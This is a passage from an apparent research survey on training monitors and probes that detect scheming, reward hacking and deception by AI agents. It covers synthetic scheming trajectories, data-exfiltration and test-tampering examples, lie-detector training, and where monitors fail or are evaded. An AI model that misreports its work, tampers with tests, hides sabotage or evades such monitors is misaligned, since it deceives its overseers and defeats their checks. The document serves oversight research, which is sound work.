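| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

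The savings are clear, but the ranking by robustness is less certain than it looks. If the last system had been as vulnerable as the third, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. Even if it had been as vulnerable as the oldest system, the chance would have been about 12%. The questions and payments also changed between tests. Taken together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

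The probe's training method solves a problem that also affects agents. The label applies to a whole exchange, although the harmful part may be a few sentences near the end. If half of the exchanges with a certain innocent opening later turn harmful, the standard loss teaches the probe to give that opening a score of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw score over the latest 16 tokens, call the result *z*ₜ at token *t*, and weight the loss at that token by

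*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ)

where the sum runs over all tokens *s* in the exchange. A passage with *z* = 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with *z* = −4. In a harmful exchange, the innocent opening hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the most suspicious-looking passage, so the probe learns to avoid false alarms. A trajectory in which a single command out of hundreds is sabotage has the same structure.

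The probe needed only about a quarter of the synthetic data, and adding more did not improve it. A probe and a fine-tuned classifier made less similar mistakes than two fine-tuned classifiers did, though all had learned from the same kind of data. Combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. Blind spots therefore depend partly on the type of overseer, and a developer can reduce some of them by combining different types, without collecting new examples.

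### Writing the trajectories of a scheming agent

Anthropic's staff knew roughly what a dangerous answer contains, and they had a model that would write one. Examples of scheming are harder to manufacture because the harm lies in a series of actions, and there are few real cases to compare with the manufactured ones.

Storf and colleagues begin with a written definition of scheming that excludes cases on which reasonable judges might disagree. They then use two generators, STRIDE and Gloom, to turn the definition into trajectories. STRIDE works as follows:

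1. A program combines a setting, an ordinary task and, for positive examples, a hidden goal. It draws on 77 settings, 376 tasks and 73 goals.
2. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the complete trajectory in one response, including the output of tools that never ran.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 rates from 1 to 10 how likely the trajectory is to come from a real test environment. Below 7, Gemini receives the criticism and tries again, usually three or four times in all.
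4. Gemini marks the messages that carry out the hidden goal, and Claude Sonnet 4 uses these notes to check the label.

In one STRIDE trajectory, a user asks an agent to evaluate two models on a safety benchmark. The agent removes duplicate questions but always keeps the version marked as easier. This makes the models look safer, and the agent describes the change to the user as an improvement in data quality.

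In early versions of STRIDE, the realism judge flagged the misbehaviour itself, and Gemini removed it in response. Harmless trajectories could therefore have entered the data set labelled as scheming. Storf and colleagues fixed this by instructing the judge and the generator to leave the misbehaviour alone.

Gloom simulates the interaction one turn at a time. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the agent, with or without a hidden goal, while another invents the response to each tool call. In one case the agent repairs a slow bank database and hides code in its monitoring tools that sends customers' records to an outside server every 15 minutes. The researchers can also tell a harmless agent to be clumsy, to train the monitor to distinguish honest mistakes from scheming. Gloom's trajectories are much longer than STRIDE's (a median of about 21,800 tokens versus 4,500), and their scheming is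 more often spread over several steps.

Both generators produce some failed examples, so Storf and colleagues use a filter to check the labels, and they give it the strategy that the generator planted. The filter only has to confirm that the agent carried out a known plan, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one. The researchers remove the description of the strategy before the monitor sees the trajectory. An ordinary monitor would be a bad filter. If it recognised 70 of 100 planted attacks, it would discard the other 30 as mislabelled, and a monitor that misses the same attacks would then catch every one left in the data.

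They kept 1,000 trajectories from each generator, half of them scheming. In a preliminary study, the ranking of candidate prompts had mostly stopped changing by that number.

### How well the monitors transferred

For testing, Storf and colleagues used 7,500 trajectories in which agents ran real code in sealed-off environments, with 1,500 from each of five settings in ControlArena, an open-source test suite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as the agent in a third of the trajectories. In the positive cases, the agent received a secret harmful side task along with its main task, and a program checked afterwards whether the agent had completed the side task.

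The researchers tested 15 prompts, 12 of them written by language models, on three monitoring models. They measured performance by partial AUROC, scaled to equal the average recall over false positive rates from 0 to 20%, so a perfect monitor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.1. The combination of prompt and model that did best on Gloom's data scored 0.853 on the test set, and the one that did best on STRIDE's scored 0.866. Monitors chosen using fictional trajectories therefore also worked on real code execution.

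These figures do not show that the monitors would work at a false positive rate of a few in a million. A score from 1 to 10 allows only a few thresholds. Even if 3,750 harmless test cases produced no false alarms, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.08%, or 800 in a million.

The researchers then tried to improve the best of the 15 prompts, both by hand, after studying the monitors' mistakes, and with two automatic prompt optimisers. Only hand revision on STRIDE significantly improved performance on the test set. Otherwise test performance stayed the same or fell, sometimes while training performance rose, which is overfitting. Correcting one mistake tended to cause others, because an added instruction, such as to be more suspicious of deleted files, affects the monitor's verdict on every trajectory. One automatically optimised prompt had grown to include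 separate advice on recruitment and content moderation, which had little to do with most of the test settings.

Fine-tuning did not break through this ceiling either. In a small pilot, Storf and colleagues trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on all 2,000 trajectories. They tested it on about 6,700 cases, having removed very long ones, so the partial AUROC scores are not comparable with those above:

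| Test setting | Minimal prompt | Best of 15 prompts | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (BashBench) | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Personal assistant (AgentDojo) | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.943 |
| Office workflows (SHADE-Arena) | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.826 |
| Code for running AI models (RogueEval) | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.737 |

Choosing a good prompt brought most of the benefit, and fine-tuning was no better overall. The remaining weakness is concentrated in two settings. In RogueEval, the side tasks include disabling oversight logs, which resembles the cases where OpenAI's coding agents weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour.

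The pilot tried only simple training methods. It trained the model to score every harmless trajectory 1 and every scheming one 10. At the highest learning rate, about 87% of the model's scores on validation data were one of these two values. The model could then no longer rank cases finely, and partial AUROC fell. Storf and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve.

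Differences between synthetic and real trajectories cannot fully explain the ceiling. The researchers selected and refined a prompt on 1,000 separate ControlArena trajectories instead of the synthetic data, and it scored 0.81 on the test set, no better than the monitors chosen on synthetic data. This check used a limited search and only some of the five settings, so it does not show how much a large collection of realistic data would help. The ceiling may also exist because an agent's actions alone do not always reveal its purpose. Monitors often missed cases in which the agent openly mentioned a suspicious step and gave a plausible technical reason for it.

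### What the discarded test cases leave out

Storf and colleagues dropped about 49% of the trajectories in which the agent had received a side task, because the program could not confirm that the agent had completed it. In some of these trajectories the agent had tried and failed, in others it had ignored the instruction, and the records did not reliably show which. Labelling them all as scheming would have put harmless behaviour among the positives, while labelling them all as harmless would have led developers to favour monitors that overlook attempts.

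The exclusion keeps the labels clean, but it means the test measures recall only on successful sabotage. To get 3,750 positives, the researchers must have started with about 7,350 assigned side tasks and discarded about 3,600. Suppose half of the discarded trajectories contained a real attempt, and the monitor catches 80% of successful attempts. Its recall over all attempts would be 67% if it caught 40% of the failed ones, and 85% if it caught 95% of them.

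A failed attempt can leave more evidence than an immediate success if the agent runs into errors and keeps retrying, or less if it gives up after a single preparatory step. A company would want to catch both failed and successful attempts, since a failed one may be its only warning before a successful one. Gloom's filter also removes failed attempts, so the prompts chosen on its data had little testing on such cases.

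Because only successful sabotage counts as a positive, the test also omits sabotage that was too difficult for the three agents in 2025, though a more capable agent might manage it. Any sabotage that a program cannot verify, such as advice subtly slanted against the user's interests, is missing too.

### Inserting failures into real trajectories

Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps most of each trajectory real. Apollo, which studies scheming, collects coding agents' trajectories from everyday use and public data sets, then alters some of them to contain a failure from a library of more than 40 detailed descriptions. These descriptions are based on either real incidents or theoretical concerns such as scheming.

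Inserting failures into real trajectories avoids several faults of wholly fictional data. The code, tool outputs and untidy user requests are real, and Apollo can collect new trajectories whenever agents change. But the inserted failure is still artificial, and a monitor could learn to detect where the insertion begins. Adding harmless insertions to the negative examples would be a sensible precaution, for the same reason that King and Zeng recommend a comparison group that has gone through the same selection.

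Programs cannot check for most of these failures, so Apollo Research has other monitors label the data. This is circular, because training a well-calibrated monitor then requires labels from a monitor that is already well calibrated. Apollo gets around this partly by giving the labelling monitor information that the final monitor will not have, such as the attack strategy. It also uses far more computing time for labelling, for example to combine many monitors or to run tools that verify an agent's claims.

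Telling the labeller what to look for works well for the failures that Apollo planted, but it doesn't help with failures already in the original data. If an agent there had quietly sabotaged its task, nobody could tell the labeller where to look, and the trajectory might become a negative example. Extra computing time may help catch some of these cases, but not those that every available model misses for the same reason.

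In Apollo's early results, combining the scores of several monitors and fine-tuning the monitors each gave clear improvements. More elaborate designs, such as debates between two monitors and monitors that investigate a trajectory step by step with tools, have not beaten the simple combinations.

Apollo also plans to automate the contest that Redwood's contractors carried out by hand. Models would search for failures that the monitor misses, the monitor would train on them, and the cycle would repeat, eventually with hundreds of different attackers. Constant retraining would deal with one of Redwood's problems, and varied attackers would make it harder for the monitor to succeed by recognising a single style. Apollo hopes that the monitor will improve with each round while the models it later oversees get no practice against it. That advantage would disappear if a developer used the monitor's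 verdicts to train those models.

### Training a monitor to weigh two explanations

Most of the data sets described so far label each example with only a verdict. In 2026 researchers trained "deliberative monitors", which also learn from written reasoning. The researchers combined STRIDE and Gloom with public collections of sabotage by coding and command-line agents, for a total of up to 8,688 trajectories.

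A teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read each trajectory and a detailed description of scheming. It listed the relevant actions, gave the best innocent explanation and the best explanation based on a hidden goal, weighed the two and assigned a score. If the score contradicted the known label, the teacher tried again with guidance based on the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked whether the reasoning rested on evidence in the trajectory, and the researchers kept the best answer if it was good enough.

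Through supervised distillation, smaller open-weight models learned to reproduce this reasoning from the trajectory and a short prompt, without the detailed description. Reinforcement learning then rewarded some of them for well-calibrated scores and for ranking dangerous trajectories above harmless ones.

The researchers tested the monitors on six data sets not used in training. Their best Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, had a higher average partial AUROC than its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several small commercial models. The strongest commercial models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did better but cost much more to run. Distillation produced most of the improvement and reinforcement learning added a little. Performance rose quickly with the first few hundred to few thousand trajectories and more slowly after that.

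This is consistent with Storf and colleagues' pilot, in which fine-tuning greatly improved on a minimal prompt but did no better than a well-chosen one. The deliberative monitors improved mainly on untrained models of the same size, and they were trained on four times as much data, from more varied sources. Still, the results show that a cheap model can learn much of an expensive model's skill from manufactured examples, which matters to a company that has to read millions of trajectories.

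The method brings back a weaker form of the filtering problem. If the teacher cannot explain a trajectory convincingly even after seeing the answer, all of its explanations may fail the check, and the training data then loses that example, which is likely to be one of the subtlest. A teacher that knows the answer may also write a persuasive argument that the evidence does not support, and a student that imitates such arguments could become too ready to accuse. The check for evidence is meant to prevent this, but it depends on another language model's judgement.

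### Recurring faults and the remedies tried

A generator's style can reveal whether a trajectory is labelled as scheming, so Storf and colleagues use the same generator for both the scheming and the harmless trajectories. STRIDE's realism judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also removes some traces of artificial writing, but only those it detects. In both ControlArena and the synthetic data, the positive examples come from models told to misbehave, and these instructions leave traces too. For example, monitors sometimes caught an agent because a comment in its code mentioned making a change subtle. An agent that schemes without being told to might not leave such a comment, so measured recall may be too high. Testing on data from a different source, as Storf and colleagues do, shows whether a monitor relies on one generator's patterns, but not whether it relies on patterns that all instructed agents share.

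Low diversity is harder to see, because even a large data set can be repetitive. STRIDE contributed about 500 scheming trajectories built on at most 73 hidden goals. If the trajectories are spread evenly across the goals, and results for the same goal have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 130 independent examples. To increase variety, Gloom generates scenarios first and then several kinds of misbehaviour for each. Anthropic's researchers used translation, paraphrase and combinations of rewriting methods, a step that Storf and colleagues largely left out and recommend for future work. For the deliberative monitors, the largest gains came from adding the collections that differed most from STRIDE, although some additions made performance worse. A developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to add a new kind of source than to run the same generator for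 longer.

Generators are also limited by what they can come up with and what they can do. STRIDE invents its tool outputs, so it can describe an agent that hijacks a brain implant, which no current test environment could reproduce. But Gemini 2.5 Pro writes the attack, and a more capable agent might go about it quite differently. ControlArena has the opposite limitation, since it includes only attacks that its agents were able to carry out. Apollo's library covers a wider range because it combines incidents with theoretical concerns. Its planned attackers could find methods that no person wrote down, but they would still be looking for ways to commit failures that somebody had already named.

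Refusals distort the data at several stages. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse to write a harmful example, or write a harmless one instead without flagging the change. Anthropic avoids this by using a model it has not trained to refuse, but outside researchers seldom have one. Storf and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Pro for STRIDE partly because it seldom refused. Content checks at commercial fine-tuning services rejected their data altogether, so their pilot used an open-weight model.

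Overseers can also refuse to judge what they are shown. In Anthropic's public trial, the automatic grader declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% for one question. Storf and colleagues removed material related to weapons of mass destruction from STRIDE because it could make a monitor refuse to judge the trajectory. When a monitor gave no usable score, they recorded a 5, which is below any strict alarm threshold. In real use, an agent working on such a weapon would therefore be among the easiest to miss, unless the developer treated a refusal as an alarm or used a monitor that does not refuse.

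Finally, the data themselves can be dangerous. A convincing collection of weapons instructions would help an attacker, and a collection of well-hidden sabotage could help someone learn to evade monitors. Redwood avoided this problem by studying injuries in fiction. Anthropic gave outside testers questions whose answers were not hazardous and withheld some details of its method. Storf and colleagues share their trajectories only with selected safety researchers. Restricting access limits misuse, but it also leaves few outsiders able to look for the faults in style, variety and labelling that would make an overseer seem better than it is.

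## Experiments with behaviours that stand in for the feared one

A developer who lacks convincing examples of a feared behaviour can train an overseer on a more common or milder proxy behaviour. A useful proxy occurs often enough for people to find and label it. It also shares a cause or a recognisable sign with the feared behaviour, so an overseer trained on the proxy may also respond to the feared behaviour. The overseer must still distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones when superficial details change, such as the wording or the type of task.

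Researchers have tried or proposed four kinds of proxy:

| Used in training | Feared | Example of the proxy | Example of the feared behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Successes | An agent deletes a test but still fails the task | An agent deletes a test and gets its broken program accepted |
| Mild or simple cases | Severe or complex cases | A model misstates a well-known fact | A model misleads its developer for weeks |
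| Instructed behaviour | Spontaneous behaviour | A model lies because the prompt told it to | A model lies to reach a goal of its own |
| Dangerous situations | Dangerous acts | A patient asks a model about a drug dose | The model knowingly recommends a harmful dose |

### Attempts in place of successes

*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a detector of reward hacking should learn from every attempted hack or only from successful ones. The language model Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to write a program that passed the tests in a file, with instructions to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In one version of the task, the model could edit the test file. In the other, the file was read-only, so the model could cheat only in the program, for instance by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected answers.

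Each of the 173,561 trajectories has two labels. The attempt label is positive if the final files contain a shortcut. GPT-5.4 made this judgement in most cases. The success label is positive only if the program also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden one. If an agent deletes one test and still fails another, the attempt label is positive and the success label is negative.

Jiang and colleagues trained the same detectors on each label. They calculated AUROC within each programming problem and averaged the results, so a detector gained nothing by learning which problems invite cheating. These are the results when the agent could edit the tests:

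| What the detector reads | Trained on attempts, tested on attempts | Trained on attempts, tested on successes | Trained on successes, tested on attempts | Trained on successes, tested on successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations while the agent writes | 0.962 | 0.752 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| The most suspicious tokens while it writes | 0.981 | 0.721 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Activations when the model rereads the files | 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
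| Activations after a question about its honesty | 0.990 | 0.815 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

An AUROC of 0.133 is far worse than guessing, because it means the detector scored an honest trajectory higher than an attempt about 87% of the time.

The training labels explain much of this. When the agent could edit the tests, 11,003 training trajectories contained an attempt but only 294 contained a success, so the success label marked nearly all the attempts as negative. Nearly all the other successes (12,036) came from read-only tasks, where tampering was impossible. About 9% of all training trajectories were positive under the success label, compared with under 3% of those attempts, so tampering with a test was statistical evidence that a trajectory was harmless.

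The problem remained when the researchers trained only on tasks with editable tests. Two detectors trained on the 294 successes scored 0.44 and 0.18 at ranking attempts above honest work. The same detectors scored 0.94 and 0.99 when trained on 294 attempts from the same problems, so the number of positive examples did not cause the problem. The success-trained detectors could tell a successful shortcut from an honest pass, but not a failed attempt from an honest failure. They may partly have learned what a passing program looks like, since detectors trained only to predict whether the tests would pass also ranked attempts below honest work. Jiang and colleagues do not think this explains the whole reversal.

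Dropping the failed attempts from the training data instead of labelling them negative raised the two figures only to 0.51 and 0.65. A developer who discarded unconfirmed sabotage from training data, as Storf and colleagues did from their test set, could therefore train an overseer that misses failed attempts.

A success label does less harm when most attempts succeed. About 79% of attempts succeeded in the read-only training data, and some detectors ranked attempts equally well under either label. Catastrophic behaviour is likely to differ, with many failed attempts for every success.

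The attempt-trained detectors scored only 0.72 to 0.82 on successes, but these scores understate how well they detected successful cheating. The success label counts failed attempts as negatives, so a detector loses points for flagging them. Among trajectories that passed the visible tests, which contain only successful cheating and honest work, the same four designs scored between 0.91 and 0.99. These higher scores cover only 17 problems. The main results on successes are also fragile, because the test trajectories with editable tests included 2,478 attempts but only 333 successes, and 80% of those successes came from three problems.

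Jiang and colleagues also used detectors to penalise the agent during reinforcement learning. In one run, the penalty came from a detector based on word frequencies. Its AUROC on the agent's passing programs fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.14 by step 240, because the agent had largely stopped writing the comments that gave its shortcuts away. By then the agent was cheating again in 46% of its passing programs. A detector that read activations, which the agent had not trained against in that run, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. In other runs, a strong penalty based on activations cut cheating from 82–91% of passing programs to 1–5%.

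### Dangerous situations in place of dangerous acts

Situations in which a mistake would be dangerous are common, even though dangerous acts are rare. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's output could do substantial harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice.

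GPT-4o wrote the training data. When the researchers asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, a few telltale words too often distinguished the two kinds. They therefore had GPT-4o invent varied situations first and then write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could classify too easily.

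On six outside data sets, which included medical records and conversations with tool-using models, the probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation of the larger models. As few as 32 labelled examples of the kind of data it would be used on improved it noticeably.

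Some of its mistakes still came from single words. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss dangerous requests phrased in ethical language, such as one for "responsible money laundering".

The scores probably overstate the probe's performance somewhat. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes, although human labels agreed well with GPT-4o's. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test data, but a deployed probe would have to judge such cases.

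Even a perfect detector of dangerous situations can only narrow the search for dangerous acts, because most medical questions, for example, get harmless answers. Suppose that 5% of a company's traffic is high-stakes and that all 10 dangerous acts in a million trajectories happen there. At the threshold above, the probe would pass on about 31,000 trajectories. If it catches dangerous acts at the same rate as other high-stakes cases, about 4 of the 10 would be among them. Dangerous acts would be 14 times as common there as in the full traffic, but the probe would have missed more than half of them. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest a much looser threshold when a stronger overseer checks the flagged cases.

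This proxy also fails when a dangerous act happens in an ordinary-looking situation. OpenAI's coding agents weakened the monitoring of AI misbehaviour during routine engineering work, and a probe for high stakes might well have missed this.

### Instructed lies in place of spontaneous ones

Telling a model to lie produces lies quickly. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash lied about 9% of the time in one setting where lying was merely useful, and about 88% of the time when the prompt told it to lie. When instructed, it also lied in more ways, such as by citing a policy that did not exist. The prompts that told it to lie included worked examples, which may explain part of the difference.

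In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether probes trained on instructed lies also detect deception in other settings. They trained several types of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression did best. One test cast the model as a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. Another test involved deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the probes' AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999.

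Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer in both directions between the two kinds of deception on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One set of prompts instructed the model to be honest or to deceive. The other gave it only a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 mini judged whether its answer was honest.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
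|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Training on the common kind of lie therefore works less well, although 0.918 is still a good score. That score may overstate performance in practice, because it comes from the combination of training and testing positions in the text that transferred best, which a developer without spontaneous lies could not have found. Probes trained on instructed lies to distinguish invented facts from omissions did much worse, recognising 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

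One possible reason is that the model in instructed examples is always both lying and obeying an instruction to lie, so a probe can learn to detect either one. Jayabahu shows how serious this problem can be, using a game where a model should report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true number and the answer the game requires are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either.

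In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned the game through rewards, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with a rival, meaning that it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings. A developer using instructed lies could apply the same idea by adding cases in which the model follows an unusual instruction but remains honest.

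Instructed cheating in code seems to transfer better. In the read-only tasks of *HackTrace*, the prompts explicitly allowed printing the expected answers. When Jiang and colleagues removed this encouragement, shortcuts fell from about 22% of trajectories to 0.9%, or 37 in 4,000. Detectors trained with the encouraging prompts caught 70% to 87% of these 37 at a strict threshold and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest trajectories. This may be because a hard-coded answer looks much the same in a program whether or not anyone encouraged it.

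### Mild and simple cases in place of severe ones

There is less evidence on whether mild cases can stand in for severe ones. Redwood's injury classifier gives reason for caution because, after training on mostly mild injuries, it rated a sentence about exploding eyes as almost certainly harmless. Simple cases have had mixed results as substitutes for complex ones. In the experiments by Canavan and colleagues, a probe trained to compare numbers detected malicious command sequences fairly well on a large model but poorly on a small one.

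Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why simple deception may be a poor guide to strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may simply have learned that whining opens doors, whereas a poker player who bluffs is reasoning about what an opponent believes. A language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the dog more than the poker player. Such reflexes may have little in common internally with planned deception, in which case a detector trained on them would not work on planned deception.

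### Lie detectors that shape another model's training

The lie detectors above only have to recognise deception, but a detector used in preference learning can also change how often a model deceives. Preference learning trains a model on judgements about which of two responses is better, so the model can learn to lie if the people or models judging prefer a convincing lie to an unwelcome truth.

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave proposed a way to use scarce expert judgement in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested it on models with up to 405 billion parameters:

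1. They train a probe on truthful and deceptive responses with known labels.
2. The probe checks the responses that the model will learn from. Flagged responses go to an expensive, reliable labeller and the rest to a cheap one that lies can fool.
3. A reward model learns to predict the labellers' preferences.
4. The language model trains to earn a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

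Simulated labellers chose between a truth and a lie. They picked the lie about 73% of the time if the probe had missed it and about 12% of the time if the probe had flagged it. With a recall of 60%, they would pick the lie in about 36% of all comparisons, so truth does better on average. But the reward model can learn which lies the probe tends to miss, and labellers still usually pick those lies over the truth.

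With the probe set to 99% recall, the share of responses that were undetected lies after training fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Larger models gave the probe clearer signals and also lied less before the final stage of training. The trend was similar but noisier in Qwen models, and the 405-billion-parameter result comes from a single run.

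The 99% recall and the 14% undetected-lie rate are consistent because they describe different text. The recall describes lies that people or other models had written in advance, whereas the 14% describes the trained model's own answers, and few of the lies it still told were detectable. In one example, an activist asks an AI assistant how a protest is going, and the assistant has information that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One trained model's answer described police patrols and counter-protesters but didn't mention the leak. The probe gave this answer a lower deception score than a truthful answer that disclosed the leak.

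False alarms became a serious problem when the probe's training data differed from the data it had to judge. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a matched probe with a recall of 90% wrongly flagged 0.3% of truthful Llama responses. A probe trained on MASK, a data set of prompts that pressure models to lie, flagged 3.7%, and one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For Qwen, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67% with probes trained on MASK, and the expensive labeller would have to review all of these false alarms.

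The source of the text also affected the results. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, when the probe was trained on other models' responses and tested on the model's own, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high recall. The researchers advise developers to train the probe on text from the same source as the text it will be used on.

A cheaper variant drops the expensive labeller and penalises every flagged response. It left about as many undetected lies as the full method, even in a test where the probe wrongly flagged up to about half of the truthful responses. False alarms may therefore do more to waste experts' time than to make the model less honest, at least in this setting, where an overseer could have spotted the lies just by reading the conversation.

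Both versions need labelled lies from the right source, and the researchers also used labelled data from the target task to set the probe's threshold. Cundy and Gleave found that when lies are rare, finding enough of them to train the probe uses most of the expensive labels.

The probe showed a more basic weakness on spontaneous lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran it on a truthful and a deceptive response to the same prompt and checked which one scored higher. It was nearly always right when the lie was instructed but did little better than guessing when the lie was spontaneous. This is much worse than Luikham's result, perhaps because comparing two responses to the same prompt removes any help from the prompt itself. The sample was small, though, and some labels look doubtful. One response labelled deceptive openly admits that shipments containing explosives had passed through the system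 undetected, as the truthful response does, so a probe that gives both the same score may be right.

### Can anyone validate a proxy?

To find out whether a proxy works, a developer has to test the overseer on the feared behaviour, but developers use proxies because they have too few examples of that behaviour. Smith and colleagues argue that for strategic deception the shortage is worse than it looks, because researchers cannot be confident about the labels of the examples they do have.

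It is hard to distinguish strategic deception from reflexive responses and from role-play. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received a MASK prompt in which a secret service agent has a reason to lie to the US president, it answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice. It was probably writing fiction and may not have been trying to deceive anyone. The insider-trading test has the same ambiguity. Prompts can also change what a model believes. After being told that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it may have been sincere. An overseer that failed to flag these responses might be working correctly.

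In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) generalise the objection. Researchers cannot safely wait for an advanced model to do serious harm, so they have to study proxies and judge how far the results apply. They may be systematically wrong in those judgements and not find out in time.

Developers can reduce this problem by labelling something easier to identify than intent, such as statements the model knows to be false. They would still need to establish what the model believes, and they would miss deception by omission, like the answer about the protest. They can also take labels from a model's written reasoning, where current models often state a plan to deceive. This gives clear positive examples, but it labels any deception the reasoning doesn't mention as honest, so a detector that only recognises talk of deception would get a perfect score.

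Another option is to train a model to hold a particular false belief and then to lie about it. Researchers would know which belief they had tried to teach, but they would still have to check that the model had learned it, which is harder when the model has been trained to hide its beliefs.

Testing individual cases by changing the circumstances is more promising. If a model tells a lie only when its context suggests that the listener will believe it, the lie is probably strategic. These investigations take a lot of work, but a test set needs far fewer cases than a training set. A handful can be enough to reject a proxy. For example, if an overseer misses 5 of 10 carefully verified cases, its recall is below 78% with 95% confidence. Showing that a proxy works takes many more cases.

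Developers can also choose target behaviours that do not depend on intent, such as deleting a test. People can check whether the agent deleted a test by reading the files. Smith and colleagues agree that detectors of such behaviour are useful, even if they reveal little about strategic deception.

Testing an overseer on several proxies gives stronger evidence than testing it on one, but the gain is smaller if the proxies share a flaw. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad overseer. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five wrongly pass it is about 0.03%. If all five use instructed lies and fail for the same reason, the chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes about such shared flaws to be a major source of false confidence.

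Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple deception might generalise well to strategic deception, but argue that a company needs evidence of this before it pauses a deployment because of an alarm. Reviewing a transcript a second time is much less disruptive, and a company can reasonably do so in response to a detector that nobody has been able to validate.

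## Experiments that leave whole kinds of failure out of training

Researchers can leave a known kind of failure out of an overseer's training data and then test whether the overseer recognises it. They use a known failure because they cannot test an overseer on one that nobody has thought of.

Researchers remove every example of one kind of failure, such as lying about a failed tool call, and train the overseer on the rest. They then set its threshold without using any examples of the omitted kind, and measure its recall on that kind. Repeating the test with other kinds shows how much the result depends on which kind is omitted. In an ordinary test, the failures are new cases of kinds that the overseer has trained on.

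### Why ready-made safety models do not suit this test

Companies such as Meta and Google publish guard models, which are overseers that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Outsiders do not know exactly what is in the large collections of safety data used to train these models, so a guard model that catches a supposedly new jailbreak may have trained on the same trick. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that ten guard models were all less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones, perhaps because they had trained on the public ones. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as business or research.

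Researchers could look for failures that no company has trained on, but finding several would be a large project in itself, and companies would soon train their next models on them.

### A benchmark with seven omitted failures

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid both problems by training their own overseers on restricted data. They start from Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 language models that have had only general pretraining. Their benchmark, MOOD, then allows further training on about 534,000 examples of ordinary instruction-following and 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. To make the labelled conversations, they took prompts from a public collection, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had another model score the harm.

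They left out seven kinds of failure and built a test set for each:

| Omitted failure | Test conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | The assistant answers a harmful request written in a simple cipher |
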